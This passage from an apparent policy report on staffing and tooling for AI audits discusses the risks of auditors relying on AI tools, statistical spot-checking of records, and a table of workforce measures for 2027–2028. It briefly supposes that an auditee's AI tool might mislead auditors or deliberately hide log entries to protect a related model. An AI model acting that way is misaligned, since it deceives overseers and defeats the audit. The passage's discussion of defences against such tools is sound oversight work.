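A tool the auditee built may miss whatever the auditee's own tests missed. It might also mislead the auditor to protect a related model, and the auditee might be able to read her questions as she types them. An auditor could avoid these risks by using a rival developer's model, but sending OpenAI's records to Anthropic's servers, for example, would reveal secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model running on the auditor's own secure machines avoids these risks without exposing the records to a competitor, though it may be less capable.

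Another option is a sealed computing environment that neither side can spy on. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one using the software PySyft, but only on small systems outside normal production. They also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. Auditors would then rely on the summary without seeing the material itself, so an unnoticed error would be especially harmful.

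People should re-read a random sample of the records the tool marked as harmless, no matter who built it. If they check *n* records and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the tool's error rate on such records is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Checking 300 records gives a limit of 1%. That is good enough for routine paperwork, but in a million log entries it would allow up to 10,000 mistakes, and one of them could be an entry that records a theft.

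Random checks are even weaker against a tool that deliberately hides one entry. An auditor can test for this by planting false entries and keeping them secret from the tool's builders, just as an inspector might plant entries to test the auditor.

### What could be ready by January 2028?

The Illinois duty begins in just over a year. California's criteria for independent verification organizations, due in May 2027, should come early enough to influence how new teams recruit.

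| Measure | Help by January 2028? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Former lab staff in limited roles | Yes | Disclosure, and waivers of confidentiality agreements |
| Consortia | Yes | Joint work during 2027 |
| Developers' own safe harbours | Yes | Developers' willingness |
| AI tools for reading records | Yes, with human checks | Money, and a model the auditee doesn't control |
| Academics and trainees | Some, in junior roles | Supervisors who start in early 2027 |
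| Secondments | A little | Institutes that can spare staff |
| Full accreditation programme | Unlikely | Agreement on the skills to test |
| Statutory safe harbour for auditors | Uncertain | A legislature that acts in 2027 |

Consortia look like the best place to start, because the Illinois audit is mainly a compliance check and accountants can already do much of it. The six companies that signed the White House accord could hire consortia for voluntary audits in 2027, so that these teams make their early mistakes and take on their first trainees before a missed problem could affect a legally required report. The supply of specialists for deep audits will grow more slowly. Someone with a strong technical background who starts training in early 2027 might be useful under supervision by 2028, but probably shouldn't lead the hardest work until 2029 or later.
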